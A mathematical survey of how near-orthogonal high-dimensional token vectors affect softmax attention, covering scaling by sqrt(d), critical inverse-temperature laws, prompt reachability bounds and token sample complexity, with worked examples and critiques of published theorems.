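It becomes noticeable when n³ is comparable to d. Bubeck, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Testing for high-dimensional geometry in random graphs*, prove that this is the true boundary. If d/n³ tends to infinity, the table for Gaussian tokens, after centring and scaling, becomes indistinguishable from independent normal noise, whatever test one applies. Mao and Wee (2026), in *Optimal detection of geometry in random graphs and kernel matrices*, give the exact distance at the boundary for spherical tokens. If d/n³ tends to a constant λ, the total variation distance between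 the table and the noise tends to

2Φ(1/(2√(6λ))) − 1,

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. They also show that no test does better in this limit than adding up the triangle products. The next table uses their formula as an approximation for finite n.

| Tokens | Distance from noise, d = 768 | Distance from noise, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
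| 20 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.999 |

A distance of 0 means that the two distributions are indistinguishable, and a distance of 1 means that a test can tell them apart without error. A short paragraph of random tokens is enough to reveal the geometry. With more than d tokens, no statistical test is needed, because the table of inner products must have eigenvalues equal to zero. For 50,000 tokens at d = 768, there are at least 49,232 of them, which independent noise would practically never produce.

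The geometry can be detected even if we know only whether each inner product exceeds a threshold. Bubeck and colleagues link the pairs of tokens that exceed it and count triangles in the resulting network, which detects the geometry when d is far below n². They extend this range to d far below n³ by counting signed triangles, in which each link counts as 1 − p and each missing link as −p, where p is the overall share of linked pairs. Centring the links in this way reduces the variance of the count from order n⁴ to order n³. In the notation of *Basic models and questions in statistical network analysis* (2016), the signal n³/√d then has to exceed √(n³ + n⁴/d), which happens when d is far below n³.

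Mao and Wee calculate how much information thresholding loses. The signal-to-noise ratio falls to 51 percent of its full-table value if half of all pairs are linked, and to about 2 percent if 1 percent are linked. Keeping only the ranking of the inner products loses no information in the limit. An increasing function such as the exponential preserves this ranking, so the geometry remains detectable when the function is applied to every entry.

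Randomness in the links makes the geometry harder to detect. Liu and Rácz compare each inner product of two Gaussian tokens with a random threshold whose standard deviation is r times that of the inner product. For r ≥ 1, they prove that detection is impossible if n³ is far below r⁴d. Counting signed triangles works if n³ is far above r⁶d, provided that either d is large enough compared with r or r is large enough compared with d. They conjecture that the true boundary is where n³ is of order r⁶d, in which case doubling the noise would have the same effect on detection as multiplying d by 64.

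Unequal coordinates make the geometry easier to detect. *Threshold for Detecting High Dimensional Geometry in Anisotropic Random Geometric Graphs* (2022) replaces d in the comparison with n³ by

(α₁² + α₂² + …)³ / (α₁³ + α₂³ + …)²,

where α₁, α₂, … are the variances of the coordinates. If all are equal, this is d. For the earlier example of 768 coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1, it is 1.25.

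## What predictable inner products do to softmax attention

Softmax attention works on one row of the table of inner products at a time, comparing the query Qx of the collecting token x with the keys Ky of n tokens y. If the keys are random and independent, the scores in a row are independent given the query, so the dependence among triples of tokens has no effect here. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so their size matters.

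A layer usually splits attention among several heads, whose queries and keys have fewer coordinates than the tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, and each query or key has 64 coordinates. From here on, d is the number of coordinates in a query or key.

### Dividing by √d or by d

Standard attention divides every inner product by √d before the softmax. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that if the coordinates of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, this gives the scores a variance of 1 at every d.

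Without the division by √d, scores at d = 128 would have a standard deviation of 11.3. Among 8,192 unrelated keys, the one with the highest score would take about three quarters of the weight on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that nearly one-hot weights early in training leave the gradients poorly scaled. The derivative of a weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which approaches 0 as w approaches 0 or 1, so training can do little to correct a large weight that a key received by chance.

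This argument applies to unrelated queries and keys. If a query and a key both have length √d and their cosine is c, their inner product is cd, which grows faster than √d. The table gives the typical size of a score for unrelated vectors and the score for identical ones.

| Inner product divided by | Unrelated, d = 64 | Identical, d = 64 | Unrelated, d = 1,024 | Identical, d = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
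| 1 | 8 | 64 | 32 | 1,024 |
| √d | 1 | 8 | 1 | 32 |
| d | 0.125 | 1 | 0.031 | 1 |

Dividing by √d keeps the scores of unrelated pairs stable as d grows, while aligned pairs require division by d. Training aligns queries with relevant keys, so some parametrisations, including μP, divide by d to keep trained scores comparable as models get wider. The drawback is that attention starts out almost uniform, because the scores of random keys then have a standard deviation of only 1/√d.

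Neither division controls the lengths of the vectors. *QUEST* (2026) separates the effects of query length and key length. A longer query multiplies every score in its row by the same factor, so it acts like a larger β for that row. A longer key receives more attention on average across queries. Against a random query, the scores of a key of twice the usual length have twice the spread. Its median weight stays the same, but its average weight is more than four times larger, because the exponential increases the weight for high scores more than it reduces the weight for low ones. *QUEST* describes how this can create a feedback loop in training, in which useful keys grow longer, receive more attention and then get larger updates.

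Some developers therefore normalise queries and keys before comparing them, which puts them on a sphere. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a tabular data model, describes runs in which attention scales grew before the gradient and training loss suddenly jumped. After the developers added normalisation, the learned gains kept growing in one layer, but the loss stayed nearly constant.

### One row with 8,192 keys

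Let a query and 8,192 independent random keys lie on the sphere of radius √d, with d = 128. Dividing each query-key inner product by √d gives a score equal to √d, or about 11.3, times the cosine between the two vectors. These scores have standard deviation 1. If the vectors lay on the unit sphere instead, multiplying their inner products by β = √d would give the same softmax weights.

The softmax denominator is the sum of 8,192 exponentials. At this scaling each has a mean close to √e, so the sum is close to 8,192√e, or about 13,500. The sum typically varies by only 1.4 percent from one set of keys to another, so a key with score s gets a weight of about exp(s)/13,500, almost regardless of the other keys.

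The largest cosine between a query and an unrelated key is near the nearest-neighbour scale √(2 ln n/d), which corresponds to a score of 4.2. The exact median of the largest score is a little lower, at 3.7, and gives a weight of only 0.29 percent, though that is 24 times the uniform share. In 99 rows out of 100, no unrelated key gets more than 0.7 percent. The sum of squared weights in a row is about what it would be if 3,100 keys shared the attention equally.

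If we add a key equal to the query, its score is 11.3 and the exponential of that score is about 82,000, so its weight is 82,000/(82,000 + 13,500), or 86 percent. A key that only resembles the query gets much less weight.

| Cosine of the added key with the query | Its weight |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.84 | 50% |
| 1 | 86% |

A cosine of 0.5 is 5.7 standard deviations from zero for a random pair, yet a key with that cosine gets only 2 percent of the attention because 8,192 small contributions together outweigh it. Retrieval also weakens as the context grows. A key identical to the query gets more than half of the attention only while n is below exp(√d − 1/2), which is about 50,000 at d = 128 and 1,800 at d = 64. If the model divided by d instead of √d, an identical key in the example would get 0.03 percent, so training would have to make the queries and keys longer before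 the head could concentrate its attention on any one key.

With Gaussian vectors, the unrelated part of the row hardly changes, but the weight of the identical key becomes less predictable. That key's score is ‖q‖²/√d, where q is the query, and it has mean 11.3 and standard deviation 1.4. The key gets 61 percent of the weight when its score is one standard deviation below the mean, and 96 percent when it is one standard deviation above.

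### Two thresholds in the same row

Because attention spreads out as n grows, several long-context models multiply their scores by a factor that increases with n. Theorists look for the critical β that separates attention spreading over ever more keys from attention collapsing onto one. Their answers, which apply to different sets of competing scores, include critical values that scale as √(log n), log n and a power of n.

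Start with independent normal scores of variance 1. Roughly n exp(−u²/2) of them lie near the value u, and each contributes exp(βu) to the denominator. The product of the two is largest at u = β. But there are practically no scores above √(2 ln n). If β is below that value, a large number of keys near u = β make up most of the sum. If β is above it, the sum depends on the few highest scores. The critical value is therefore

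β = √(2 ln n),

which is 4.2 for 8,192 keys. The β = 1 of the example is well below it, and accordingly no unrelated key stood out.

The same calculation appears in the Random Energy Model from physics, in which the energies of a disordered system are independent normal variables. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2026) uses this parallel to study transformers before training. The two failures are rank collapse, in which all tokens become alike, and entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on very few keys. The paper treats the scores as correlated Gaussian variables and obtains a critical β of order √(log n) with the replica method, a heuristic from physics.

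Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, let each token attend to itself as well as to the others. Their tokens have length 1 after normalisation, and every pair has the same positive cosine ρ. A token's own score is then β, and all its other scores are βρ. With β = γ ln n, the token's own exponential is n^γ, while the others add up to about n · n^(γρ). The two are equal when γ = 1 + γρ, which gives

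γ = 1/(1 − ρ).

Below this threshold the weights become uniform as n grows, and above it each token attends only to itself. Chen and colleagues also prove that, after one layer without a residual connection, the common cosine tends to 1 below the threshold, to 4ρ/(1 + 3ρ) at the threshold and to its old value ρ above it. For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is γ = 2 and the three limits are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. A residual connection, which adds the original token back to the output, weakens the contraction but does not change the threshold.

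Both laws apply to the row of 8,192 keys. In measurements on the unit sphere, the key identical to the query gets half of the weight at β = 9.4, close to ln 8,192 = 9.0. A single unrelated key would dominate the others only once β reached about √(2d ln n), or 48. The usual scaling, β = 11.3, is above the first value and far below the second, so an exact match gets most of the weight, but no single unrelated key dominates the others.

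### Tokens on a half-sphere do not have positive cosines

Requiring equal cosines is a severe restriction, since n such tokens need about n dimensions. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem, which only requires all pairwise cosines to lie between two constants ρ₁ and ρ₂, both strictly between 0 and 1. Tokens contract if γ < 1/(1 − ρ₁), and attention leaves them unchanged if γ > 1/(1 − ρ₂). Chen and colleagues remark that independent tokens distributed uniformly on a half-sphere satisfy the cosine bounds with high probability.

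That remark is wrong. Take the half-sphere on which the first coordinate is positive. The mean of a token is zero in every other coordinate and about √(2/(πd)) in the first. Two independent tokens therefore have a mean cosine of

2/(πd),

the squared length of that mean. The spread is much larger. Any full-sphere token becomes a half-sphere token if we reverse it whenever its first coordinate is negative, and reversing a token does not change a squared cosine. The mean squared cosine is thus exactly 1/d, as on the full sphere. At d = 128 the mean cosine is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.088, so about 48 percent of pairs still have a negative cosine. The chance that even ten tokens have only positive cosines is below one in a billion.

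The problem gets worse with more tokens. At fixed d, a large collection contains pairs near opposite edges of the half-sphere, with cosines close to −1, and pairs that nearly coincide, with cosines close to 1.

The assumption holds for tokens with a strong enough common direction. Suppose each token is √ρ times a shared unit vector plus √(1 − ρ) times a random unit vector perpendicular to it. The cosine between two tokens is then ρ + (1 − ρ)u, where u is the cosine between their random unit vectors, which lie in d − 1 dimensions. Among 8,192 tokens at d = 128, the lowest u is around −0.46, so every cosine is positive only if ρ exceeds about 0.32.

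The theorem is correct, but its conclusion about contraction does not carry over to nearly orthogonal tokens. For exactly orthogonal tokens without a residual connection, the squared length of an output is roughly proportional to n^(2γ) + n, and the inner product of two outputs to n + 2n^γ. Their cosine tends to 1 for γ < 1/2 and to 0 for γ > 1/2. Between γ = 1/2 and γ = 1, each token gives almost all its attention to the others, yet the outputs stay nearly orthogonal. This is because the other tokens average to a short vector, whereas tokens with a common positive cosine would reinforce one another.

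### When nearby keys decide

Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, fix the query and the dimension and let the number of random keys on the unit sphere grow without limit. Eventually some keys lie very close to the query. A key at a small distance r from the query has a cosine of about 1 − r²/2, so the softmax gives comparable weights to keys within a distance of order 1/√β. The sphere has d − 1 dimensions locally, and the expected number of keys in that neighbourhood is of order

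n β^(−(d−1)/2).

The critical scale for β is n^(2/(d−1)). If β grows faster than this, the nearest key receives all the weight, and if it grows more slowly, attention averages over more and more keys as n increases. At the critical scale, a few of the nearest keys share the weight, in proportions that remain random however large n becomes. If the keys lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface that contains the query, the exponent depends on the dimension of that surface instead of d.

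Bruno and colleagues attribute the differences between the published laws to the geometry of the scores. For uniform keys, one calculation shows how the square-root law turns into theirs. About n(1 − c²)^((d−1)/2) keys have a cosine above c, so the best cosine is near c* = √(1 − n^(−2/(d−1))). The rate at which the logarithm of the count grows just below c* gives the critical value

β = (d − 1)c*/(1 − c*²).

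This is close to √(2d ln n), the normal-score law in unit-sphere terms, when ln n is much smaller than d, and close to (d − 1)n^(2/(d−1)), the law of Bruno and colleagues, when ln n is much larger than d. At d = 128, even a nearest key with a cosine of 0.9 would require more than 10⁴⁵ keys, so isotropic keys cannot reach the second regime in practice. That regime could matter for keys confined to a few dimensions.

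The table shows how much each law raises β when the context grows 16-fold, from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens.

| Competing scores | Critical β grows as | Increase in β |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal scores | √(log n) | 1.14 times |
| A token's own score against equal scores | log n | 1.31 times |
| Uniform keys, d = 5 | √n | 4 times |
| Uniform keys, d = 128, limiting law | n^(2/127) | 1.04 times |

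The last row is misleading at these lengths. The full formula for uniform keys at d = 128 gives an increase by a factor of 1.18, which is much closer to the square-root law.

### Counting the competitors

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, replace these special cases with a rule for any row of scores. Let N(t) be the number of keys whose score is within t of the highest, including the highest itself. They define

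Λ = the largest value of ln N(t) / t over all t > 0.

A competitor at gap t has exp(−βt) times the winner's weight, so N(t) competitors can together have significant weight only if β is not much larger than ln N(t)/t. Hayase and Karakida prove that Λ is the critical scale for β. The difference between the two largest weights vanishes if β/Λ tends to 0, and the winner's weight tends to 1 if β/Λ tends to infinity. Their proof also shows that in any single row with β > Λ, the winner's weight is at least 1 − Λ/β.

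Each of the earlier laws follows from a different count N(t). With equal cosines, N jumps from 1 to n at the gap 1 − ρ, so Λ = ln n/(1 − ρ), which is the threshold of Chen and colleagues. For normal scores, ln N(t) is roughly √(2 ln n) t − t²/2, so Λ is of order √(2 ln n). For uniform keys, the same calculation gives the formula with c*. In the row of 8,192 keys, adding the identical key lowers Λ from around 4 to 0.74. A single relevant token can therefore move a row across the critical scale while barely changing n.

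Hayase and Karakida then tested the rule on two trained models. They assumed that β grows as (log n)^ξ and looked for the best exponent ξ. Qwen's own scaling has ξ = 1. The long-context method YaRN multiplies both queries and keys by 1 + 0.1 ln(n/n₀), where n₀ is the training length, so the score contains this factor squared and ξ = 2.

One experiment varied ξ in Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on windows of 8,192 tokens, and measured how well the model predicted the text of books and scientific papers. The best values of ξ were compared with exponents estimated from the attention scores alone, using the growth of Λ. In another experiment, GPT-124M, the smallest GPT-2 architecture, was trained from scratch with a learnable inverse temperature at each of its 1,024 positions.

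| Model and setting | Best or learned ξ | ξ estimated from Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 16,384 tokens | 2.5 | 2.31 to 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, 32,768 tokens | 2.0 | 1.74 to 1.76 |
| GPT-124M, up to 1,024 tokens | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The two columns agree on whether the exponent is above or below 1, which supports the view that no single law fits every model. The exponents themselves are less certain. Because the logarithm changes slowly, an exponent of 2.5 at 16,384 tokens multiplies the last scores by 1.20, compared with 1.08 for ξ = 1. At 32,768 tokens, the corresponding factors are 1.33 and 1.15. The estimated exponent also fell by more than 0.5 when the window doubled, whereas a true power law would have a constant exponent.

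In a more direct check, Hayase and Karakida computed Λ for 45,467 individual attention rows of Qwen-7B-Chat and recalculated the weights with β set to multiples of Λ. At β = Λ/2, the median largest weight was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on the text and window. It rose to 0.40 to 0.45 at β = Λ and 0.62 to 0.64 at β = 1.5Λ. Λ thus marks the change from shared to concentrated attention even in trained scores, which are neither Gaussian nor equally spaced. But the theory requires the scores as input and does not predict Λ from a model's architecture or training data.

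### One curve for every pair

Geshkovski and colleagues follow the cosines between tokens through many layers, treating depth as a continuous time t. In their model, each token moves along the unit sphere towards the attention-weighted average of all n tokens. Q, K and V are identity matrices, and there are no feed-forward layers.

If the tokens start exactly orthogonal, symmetry keeps all their pairwise cosines equal. The common value γ(t), unrelated to the factor γ above, starts at 0 and obeys

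dγ/dt = 2e^(βγ)(1 − γ)((n − 1)γ + 1) / (e^β + (n − 1)e^(βγ)).

The factor 1 − γ stops the motion when the tokens meet, and the factor (n − 1)γ + 1 speeds it up as the cosine γ grows. The term e^β in the denominator comes from each token's attention to itself, which does not move the token. The initial speed is 2/(e^β + n − 1), so self-attention roughly halves it at β = ln n, where a token's weight on itself equals its total weight on n orthogonal tokens. For β = 0 the equation has an exact solution, in which the cosine reaches one half at t = ½ ln(n + 1), which is 1.7 for 32 tokens and 4.5 for 8,192.

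Random tokens in high dimension start nearly orthogonal, and Geshkovski and colleagues prove that they stay near this curve. For fixed n and β and sufficiently large d, with probability at least 1 − 2n²d^(−1/64), every pairwise cosine differs from γ(t) at every time t by at most the smaller of

2C^(nt) √(log d / d) and κe^(−λt),

where C = e^(10 max(1, β)), and κ and λ are positive constants that depend on n and β. The first bound controls the early layers, where the small initial differences can grow. The second applies later, when all the tokens approach a single point and every cosine approaches 1.

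With these constants, the theorem applies only at very large d and guarantees nothing at practical dimensions. Even for two tokens, the guaranteed probability is positive only if d exceeds 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Simulations suggest that the curve is useful at much smaller d. With 32 random tokens, the time at which the tokens came together approached the predicted time as d rose from 2 to 1,024. In two dimensions, the tokens lingered in two clusters at β = 4 and three at β = 9, so no single cosine could describe them. Geshkovski and colleagues left the case of random Q, K and V as an open problem, although their simulations of it, with 32 tokens in 128 dimensions, also showed sharp transitions.

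## Theoretical bounds that depend on how tokens are arranged

Huge constants, like those in the theorem about the common curve of cosines, appear often in the theory of attention. Many of them come from bounding an unknown inner product ⟨x, y⟩ by ‖x‖‖y‖, the largest value that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows. Two tokens reach that value only if they point in the same direction. For random tokens, the inner product is typically smaller by a factor of √d, or 27.7 at d = 768.

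Because the softmax exponentiates its scores, a factor of 27.7 matters more than it might in a sum. The table shows the effect at d = 768 for three ways of scaling the tokens.

| Tokens and scaling | Largest possible score | Typical score | Ratio of their exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length 1, β = 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 2.6 |
| Length √d, divided by √d | 27.7 | 1 | 4 × 10¹¹ |
| Length √d, not divided | 768 | 27.7 | about 10³²¹ |

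A bound built on the largest possible score is still true for random tokens. It may just be so loose that it excludes nothing.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat prompting as a problem in control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system. An attention layer receives m tokens of fixed text and k freely chosen prompt tokens. They ask whether any prompt can make the layer return a desired vector y* at a given position in the fixed text.

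The output at that position is the sum of one part from the fixed tokens and one from the prompt. Bhargava and colleagues split each part into a component along y* and an orthogonal remainder. For the output to equal y*, the two remainders must cancel, so the remainder from the prompt must be as long as the one from the fixed tokens.

Let g be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the fixed tokens and h the same sum for the prompt tokens. If z is the output without a prompt, then with a prompt the fixed tokens contribute gz/(g + h) to the output. The prompt contributes a vector of length at most hσM/(g + h), where M is the largest length of a prompt token and σ is the most by which the value matrix can stretch a vector. To reach y*, the prompt's contribution must cancel gz⊥/(g + h), where z⊥ is the part of z orthogonal to y*. This is impossible whenever g‖z⊥‖ exceeds hσM.

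Cauchy–Schwarz enters because h depends on the unknown scores of the prompt. None of these scores can exceed

a = σ_Q σ_K M M′ / √d,

where M′ is the largest length of a fixed token, and σ_Q and σ_K are the largest stretches of the query and key matrices. Hence h is at most k exp(a), and the theorem states that no prompt of k tokens can produce y* if

‖z⊥‖ > k exp(a) σM / g.

For example, at d = 768, suppose all tokens have length √768, the fixed text consists of 1,000 random tokens, and Q, K and V are independent random rotations, which preserve length. Then g is about 1,650. The next table gives the right-hand side for each prompt token under different assumptions about its score.

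| Score of a prompt token | Its exponential | Right-hand side per prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy–Schwarz limit, 27.7 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Best of 50,000 random tokens, about 4.2 | 65 | 1.1 |
| Average over random tokens | 1.65 | 0.028 |

In this example, the output z has a length of about 1.8, and no arrangement of the fixed tokens could make it longer than 27.7. The theorem therefore rules out nothing when used with the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, even for a one-token prompt. The fixed text would need to be about 18 trillion tokens long before the condition could hold for a typical z.

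Using a finite vocabulary can fix this problem, but averaging over random tokens cannot, because people who write prompts do not choose tokens at random. The proof uses a only as an upper limit on the scores, so it still holds if a is the largest score of any vocabulary token against the given query. For a random vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the condition then rules out one-token prompts, since 1.8 exceeds 1.1, but not two-token prompts. This works only in the first layer, because in later layers a prompt token's vector also depends on the tokens around it and no longer comes from a fixed list.

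Splitting attention into heads makes the original bound worse. Suppose Q and K each keep 64 orthogonal directions out of 768 and discard the others. They still don't lengthen any vector, but the divisor falls to √64 = 8, so a rises to 768/8 = 96 and its exponential to about 5 × 10⁴¹. The typical score is still 1 because a random token keeps only a twelfth of its squared length in the head, which the bound doesn't account for.

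### How many selected tokens a head can tell apart

*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) examines whether attention can separate the tokens it selects from the rest. It begins with a bound based on vector lengths. If Δ is the product of the query and key lengths divided by √d, every softmax weight among n keys lies between exp(−2Δ)/n and exp(2Δ)/n. For vectors with 64 coordinates and length 8, Δ is 8 and the upper limit is 8.9 million/n. Since no weight can exceed 1, this limit is informative only for contexts of more than 8.9 million tokens. A weight can come close to it only if one key points along the query and all the others point the opposite way. Among 1,024 random keys, the largest weight is typically about 14/n.

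Their main geometric result, Theorem 2, assumes that tokens are uniform on a sphere of radius M and that no two are closer than δ. A head selects the N tokens with the largest weights w₁, …, w_N and adds them up to get the context vector s = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N. A selected token counts as distinguishable if its weighted vector wᵢxᵢ lies within a radius r of s. The theorem states that the expected share of distinguishable tokens is at least

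1 − (ξ₁ + … + ξ_N) / (rN)

and at most the average over the selected tokens of

exp(−(r − ξᵢ)² / (16M²)).

Here ξᵢ² = M² Σ wⱼ² + (M² − δ²/2) Σ wⱼwₖ, where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different tokens and both sums leave out token i.

The quantity ξᵢ is an upper bound on the typical distance between wᵢxᵢ and s. The difference s − wᵢxᵢ is the weighted sum of the other selected tokens. Its squared length contains a term wⱼ²M² for each of these tokens and a term wⱼwₖ⟨xⱼ, xₖ⟩ for each pair. Two tokens at least δ apart have an inner product of at most M² − δ²/2, and the theorem uses this limit for every pair. Since xᵢ is not part of this sum, whether it is "distinguishable" from the context vector depends on the directions of the other selected tokens, not on its own direction.

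Random tokens on the sphere have a mean inner product of 0, so the pair terms vanish on average. For 16 selected tokens of weight 1/16 each at d = 768, the distance is about 0.24M. If we set δ to the smallest distance between any two of 1,024 random tokens, where the closest pair has a cosine of about 0.17, ξ is larger, at 0.44M, because the formula treats every pair as if it were the closest one. If δ is 0, ξ is 0.94M. This is √15 times the distance of 0.24M, because the sum of 15 aligned vectors is typically √15 times as long as the sum of 15 random ones.

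Mudarisov and colleagues then measured the share in all 144 heads of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, using chapters of *War and Peace* as input. They normalised the embeddings to equal length and set r to the distance from s to the nearest unselected token. The share fell until N reached about 16, then levelled off between 70 and 85 percent. They conclude that a head can distinguish no more than about 80 percent of the tokens it selects, even under ideal spherical conditions. They suggest treating a drop to 70 to 80 percent as a sign that a head has reached its capacity.

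The measurement is informative, but the theorem does not explain it. The upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a bounded random quantity strays from its mean. The proof uses only the fact that the distance lies between 0 and 2M, so the bound does not depend on the dimension. With both r and ξᵢ in that range, (r − ξᵢ)² is at most 4M², and the exponential is at least exp(−1/4), or 0.78, however the tokens are arranged. For the radius used in the experiment, neither r nor ξᵢ can exceed M because the weights add up to 1, so the bound is always at least exp(−1/16), or 0.94. An upper bound this high is consistent with the observed 70 to 85 percent, but it would be equally consistent with 20 percent.

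Even the figure of 0.78 is partly due to a loose constant in the proof, which has 16M² in the denominator where the standard form of Hoeffding's inequality has 2M². The standard form would lower the smallest possible value to 0.14. If the directions were independent, a far stronger bound would be possible. In the example with 16 equal weights, the distance has a standard deviation of only 0.006M. Almost none of the selected tokens would therefore lie within a radius of 0.2M, but the theorem's upper bound is 0.996.

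The proof also has a gap. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that a distance falls below r when r is smaller than the mean distance. The proof replaces the mean with the larger value ξᵢ, which lowers the bound on that probability, so the new inequality doesn't follow from Hoeffding's. When r is larger than the mean, the stated bound can be false. Suppose a head selects two orthogonal tokens of weight 0.3 each and spreads the remaining weight thinly over a thousand others. Each selected token's distance from s is exactly 0.3M, which is also ξᵢ, and the nearest unselected token is about 0.42M away. Both selected tokens are distinguishable, so the share is 1, while the theorem's upper bound is 0.999. The violation is tiny, but it shows that a valid version needs a lower limit on the mean distance instead of an upper one.

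If ideal spherical tokens were exactly orthogonal, every selected token in this experiment would be distinguishable, because its squared distance from s would be ‖s‖² − wᵢ²M², while that of an unselected token j would be ‖s‖² + wⱼ²M². Random tokens at d = 768 come close to this when the weights are equal, with over 99 percent of 16 selected tokens distinguishable. But if one token has a weight of 0.5 and fifteen others have 0.02 each, the expected share is about 72 percent, because a small random overlap with the dominant token is enough to push a light token out of the ball. The range observed in GPT-2 could therefore reflect how unevenly heads distribute their weight, as well as any departure from random directions. Mudarisov and colleagues acknowledge that real embeddings may not be isotropic (spread evenly over all directions).

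Another theorem in the same paper gives an upper bound on the total distance between s and all the unselected tokens. For N equally weighted, orthogonal tokens in a long context, the bound's main term is too large by a factor of √N (about 2.2 for N = 5), because it adds the lengths of the selected tokens as if they were parallel. In GPT-2 with N = 5, the measured distance grew roughly linearly with context length, as predicted, and stayed well below the bound.

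### How many tokens attention needs

Attention over n tokens is an average over a sample, and it approaches a limit as n grows. In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026) study how fast this happens. They keep the trained matrices fixed, draw n independent tokens from one distribution, and compare the output for a query x with its limit for infinitely many tokens.

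Their first theorem covers all queries of length at most R at once. Write A for the matrix that turns a query into its scores, so the score of y is ⟨Ax, y⟩. The theorem describes the tokens by a matrix Σ that limits their spread in every direction, in the sense that the mean of exp(⟨t, y⟩) is at most exp(⟨t, Σt⟩/2) for every vector t. Except with a small probability, the error is then at most a constant times

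exp(8R² ‖Σ^(1/2) A‖²) / √n.

The double bars around a matrix denote the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound depends heavily on what is known about Σ, which has to be the identity if tokens are only known to have length at most 1, but can be the identity divided by d if they are uniform on the unit sphere. The table evaluates the exponential factor at d = 768 for R = 1 and the usual scaling, in which A is √d times the identity. Bohbot and colleagues also prove versions for bounded tokens and for Gaussian tokens, with different exponents.

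| What the proof uses | Exponential factor |
|---|---|
| Length at most 1, general theorem | about 10²⁶⁶⁸ |
| Length at most 1, version for bounded tokens | about 10²⁴ |
| Uniform directions, general theorem | 2,981 |
| Gaussian tokens with variance 1/d | 2.7 |

Knowing that directions are uniform thus reduces the general theorem's factor by more than 2,600 orders of magnitude. But the constant in front undoes much of this gain, because it contains 5^(d/2), which is about 10²⁶⁸ at d = 768. The Gaussian version has a factor of more than 2^d. These theorems establish the rate 1/√n but can't be used to choose the number of tokens.

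The exponential growth with d comes from requiring one guarantee to hold for every query. For a single fixed query and Gaussian tokens, the exponential factor is exp(‖Σ^(1/2)Ax‖²/2), which is 1.65 here, and no factor grows exponentially with d. A direct calculation gives nearly the same answer: at the usual scaling, n unequally weighted random tokens average out as well as n/e equally weighted ones, so the output typically differs from its limit by √(e/n), or 1.65/√n.

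In self-attention the queries come from the same distribution as the keys, and some of them are unusually long. Bohbot and colleagues therefore also study the output averaged over all tokens. For Gaussian tokens the error falls as n to the power −b, up to logarithmic factors, with

b = 1 / (2(1 + H²)), where H = ‖Σ^(1/2) A Σ^(1/2)‖.

H, called the attention horizon, is the largest score two tokens can have when both are within one standard deviation of the mean, with distance measured in units that fit the token distribution. The exponent b comes from balancing two quantities. For queries R standard deviations out in the most sensitive direction, the error is about exp(H²R²/2)/√n. Queries beyond R make up a share of about exp(−R²/2). As R increases, the error grows and the share shrinks. They are equal when R² = ln n/(1 + H²), and both are then n^(−b).

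For tokens that are only sub-Gaussian, the proof gives an exponent of 1/(2(1 + 32H²)) instead. Standard Gaussian tokens with the usual scaling have H = 1/√d, so at d = 768 the two formulas give 0.499 and 0.480, both close to the usual one half. If the proof used only the token length √d, it would have to set H = √d in the second formula. The exponent would drop to 0.00002, and halving the error would take more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as many tokens.

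The tokens themselves can also make H large. In the earlier example of 768 Gaussian coordinates, one has a standard deviation of 10 and the rest have 1. With the usual scaling, H rises from 0.036 to 3.6 and the Gaussian exponent falls from 0.499 to 0.036. Halving the error then requires about 280 million times as many tokens, instead of four times as many.

In simulations with Gaussian tokens in four dimensions, the measured exponents followed the Gaussian formula closely over a wide range of H. For larger H, the error of the mean fell too slowly to fit any power of n. In the extreme case, where each query attends only to its highest-scoring key, Bohbot and colleagues prove for one-dimensional Gaussian tokens that the error of the average output falls only as 1/√(ln n), so going from a thousand tokens to a million reduces it by a factor of 1.4. They also simulated tokens distributed uniformly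 on the unit sphere in 50 dimensions and measured how the exponent varied with H.

The next experiments used BigBird-RoBERTa, a 12-layer model with 768 coordinates, and about 500,000 tokens each from Wikipedia in three languages and from news articles. Samples of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens converged more slowly than 1/√n, and layers with a larger H converged more slowly still. The same pattern appeared in BERT and with samples that favoured nearby tokens, which breaks the assumption of independence. In a final test, the model classified scientific papers into 11 subjects. Its accuracy was 86.4 percent with all keys and 84.5 percent when each query attended to a random quarter of them, about 1,100. Doubling that number added only 0.7 points.

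These results support H as a predictor of which layers need many tokens, but they do not confirm the number 32 in the sub-Gaussian exponent, which comes from the proof technique. It is also unknown whether the Gaussian exponent is the best possible in general.

### Short outputs from random tokens

Some proofs put near-orthogonality to work directly. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, bound the length of the very first attention output. They draw n tokens uniformly from the unit sphere, set β = 1 and assume that neither V nor the product of Q and K stretches any vector. If n ln n lies between d and exp(√d), all n outputs have length at most

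C(√(ln n / n) + (ln n)/d)

with high probability, for some constant C. Without the assumption of random directions, the only possible bound would be 1, since identical tokens average to themselves.

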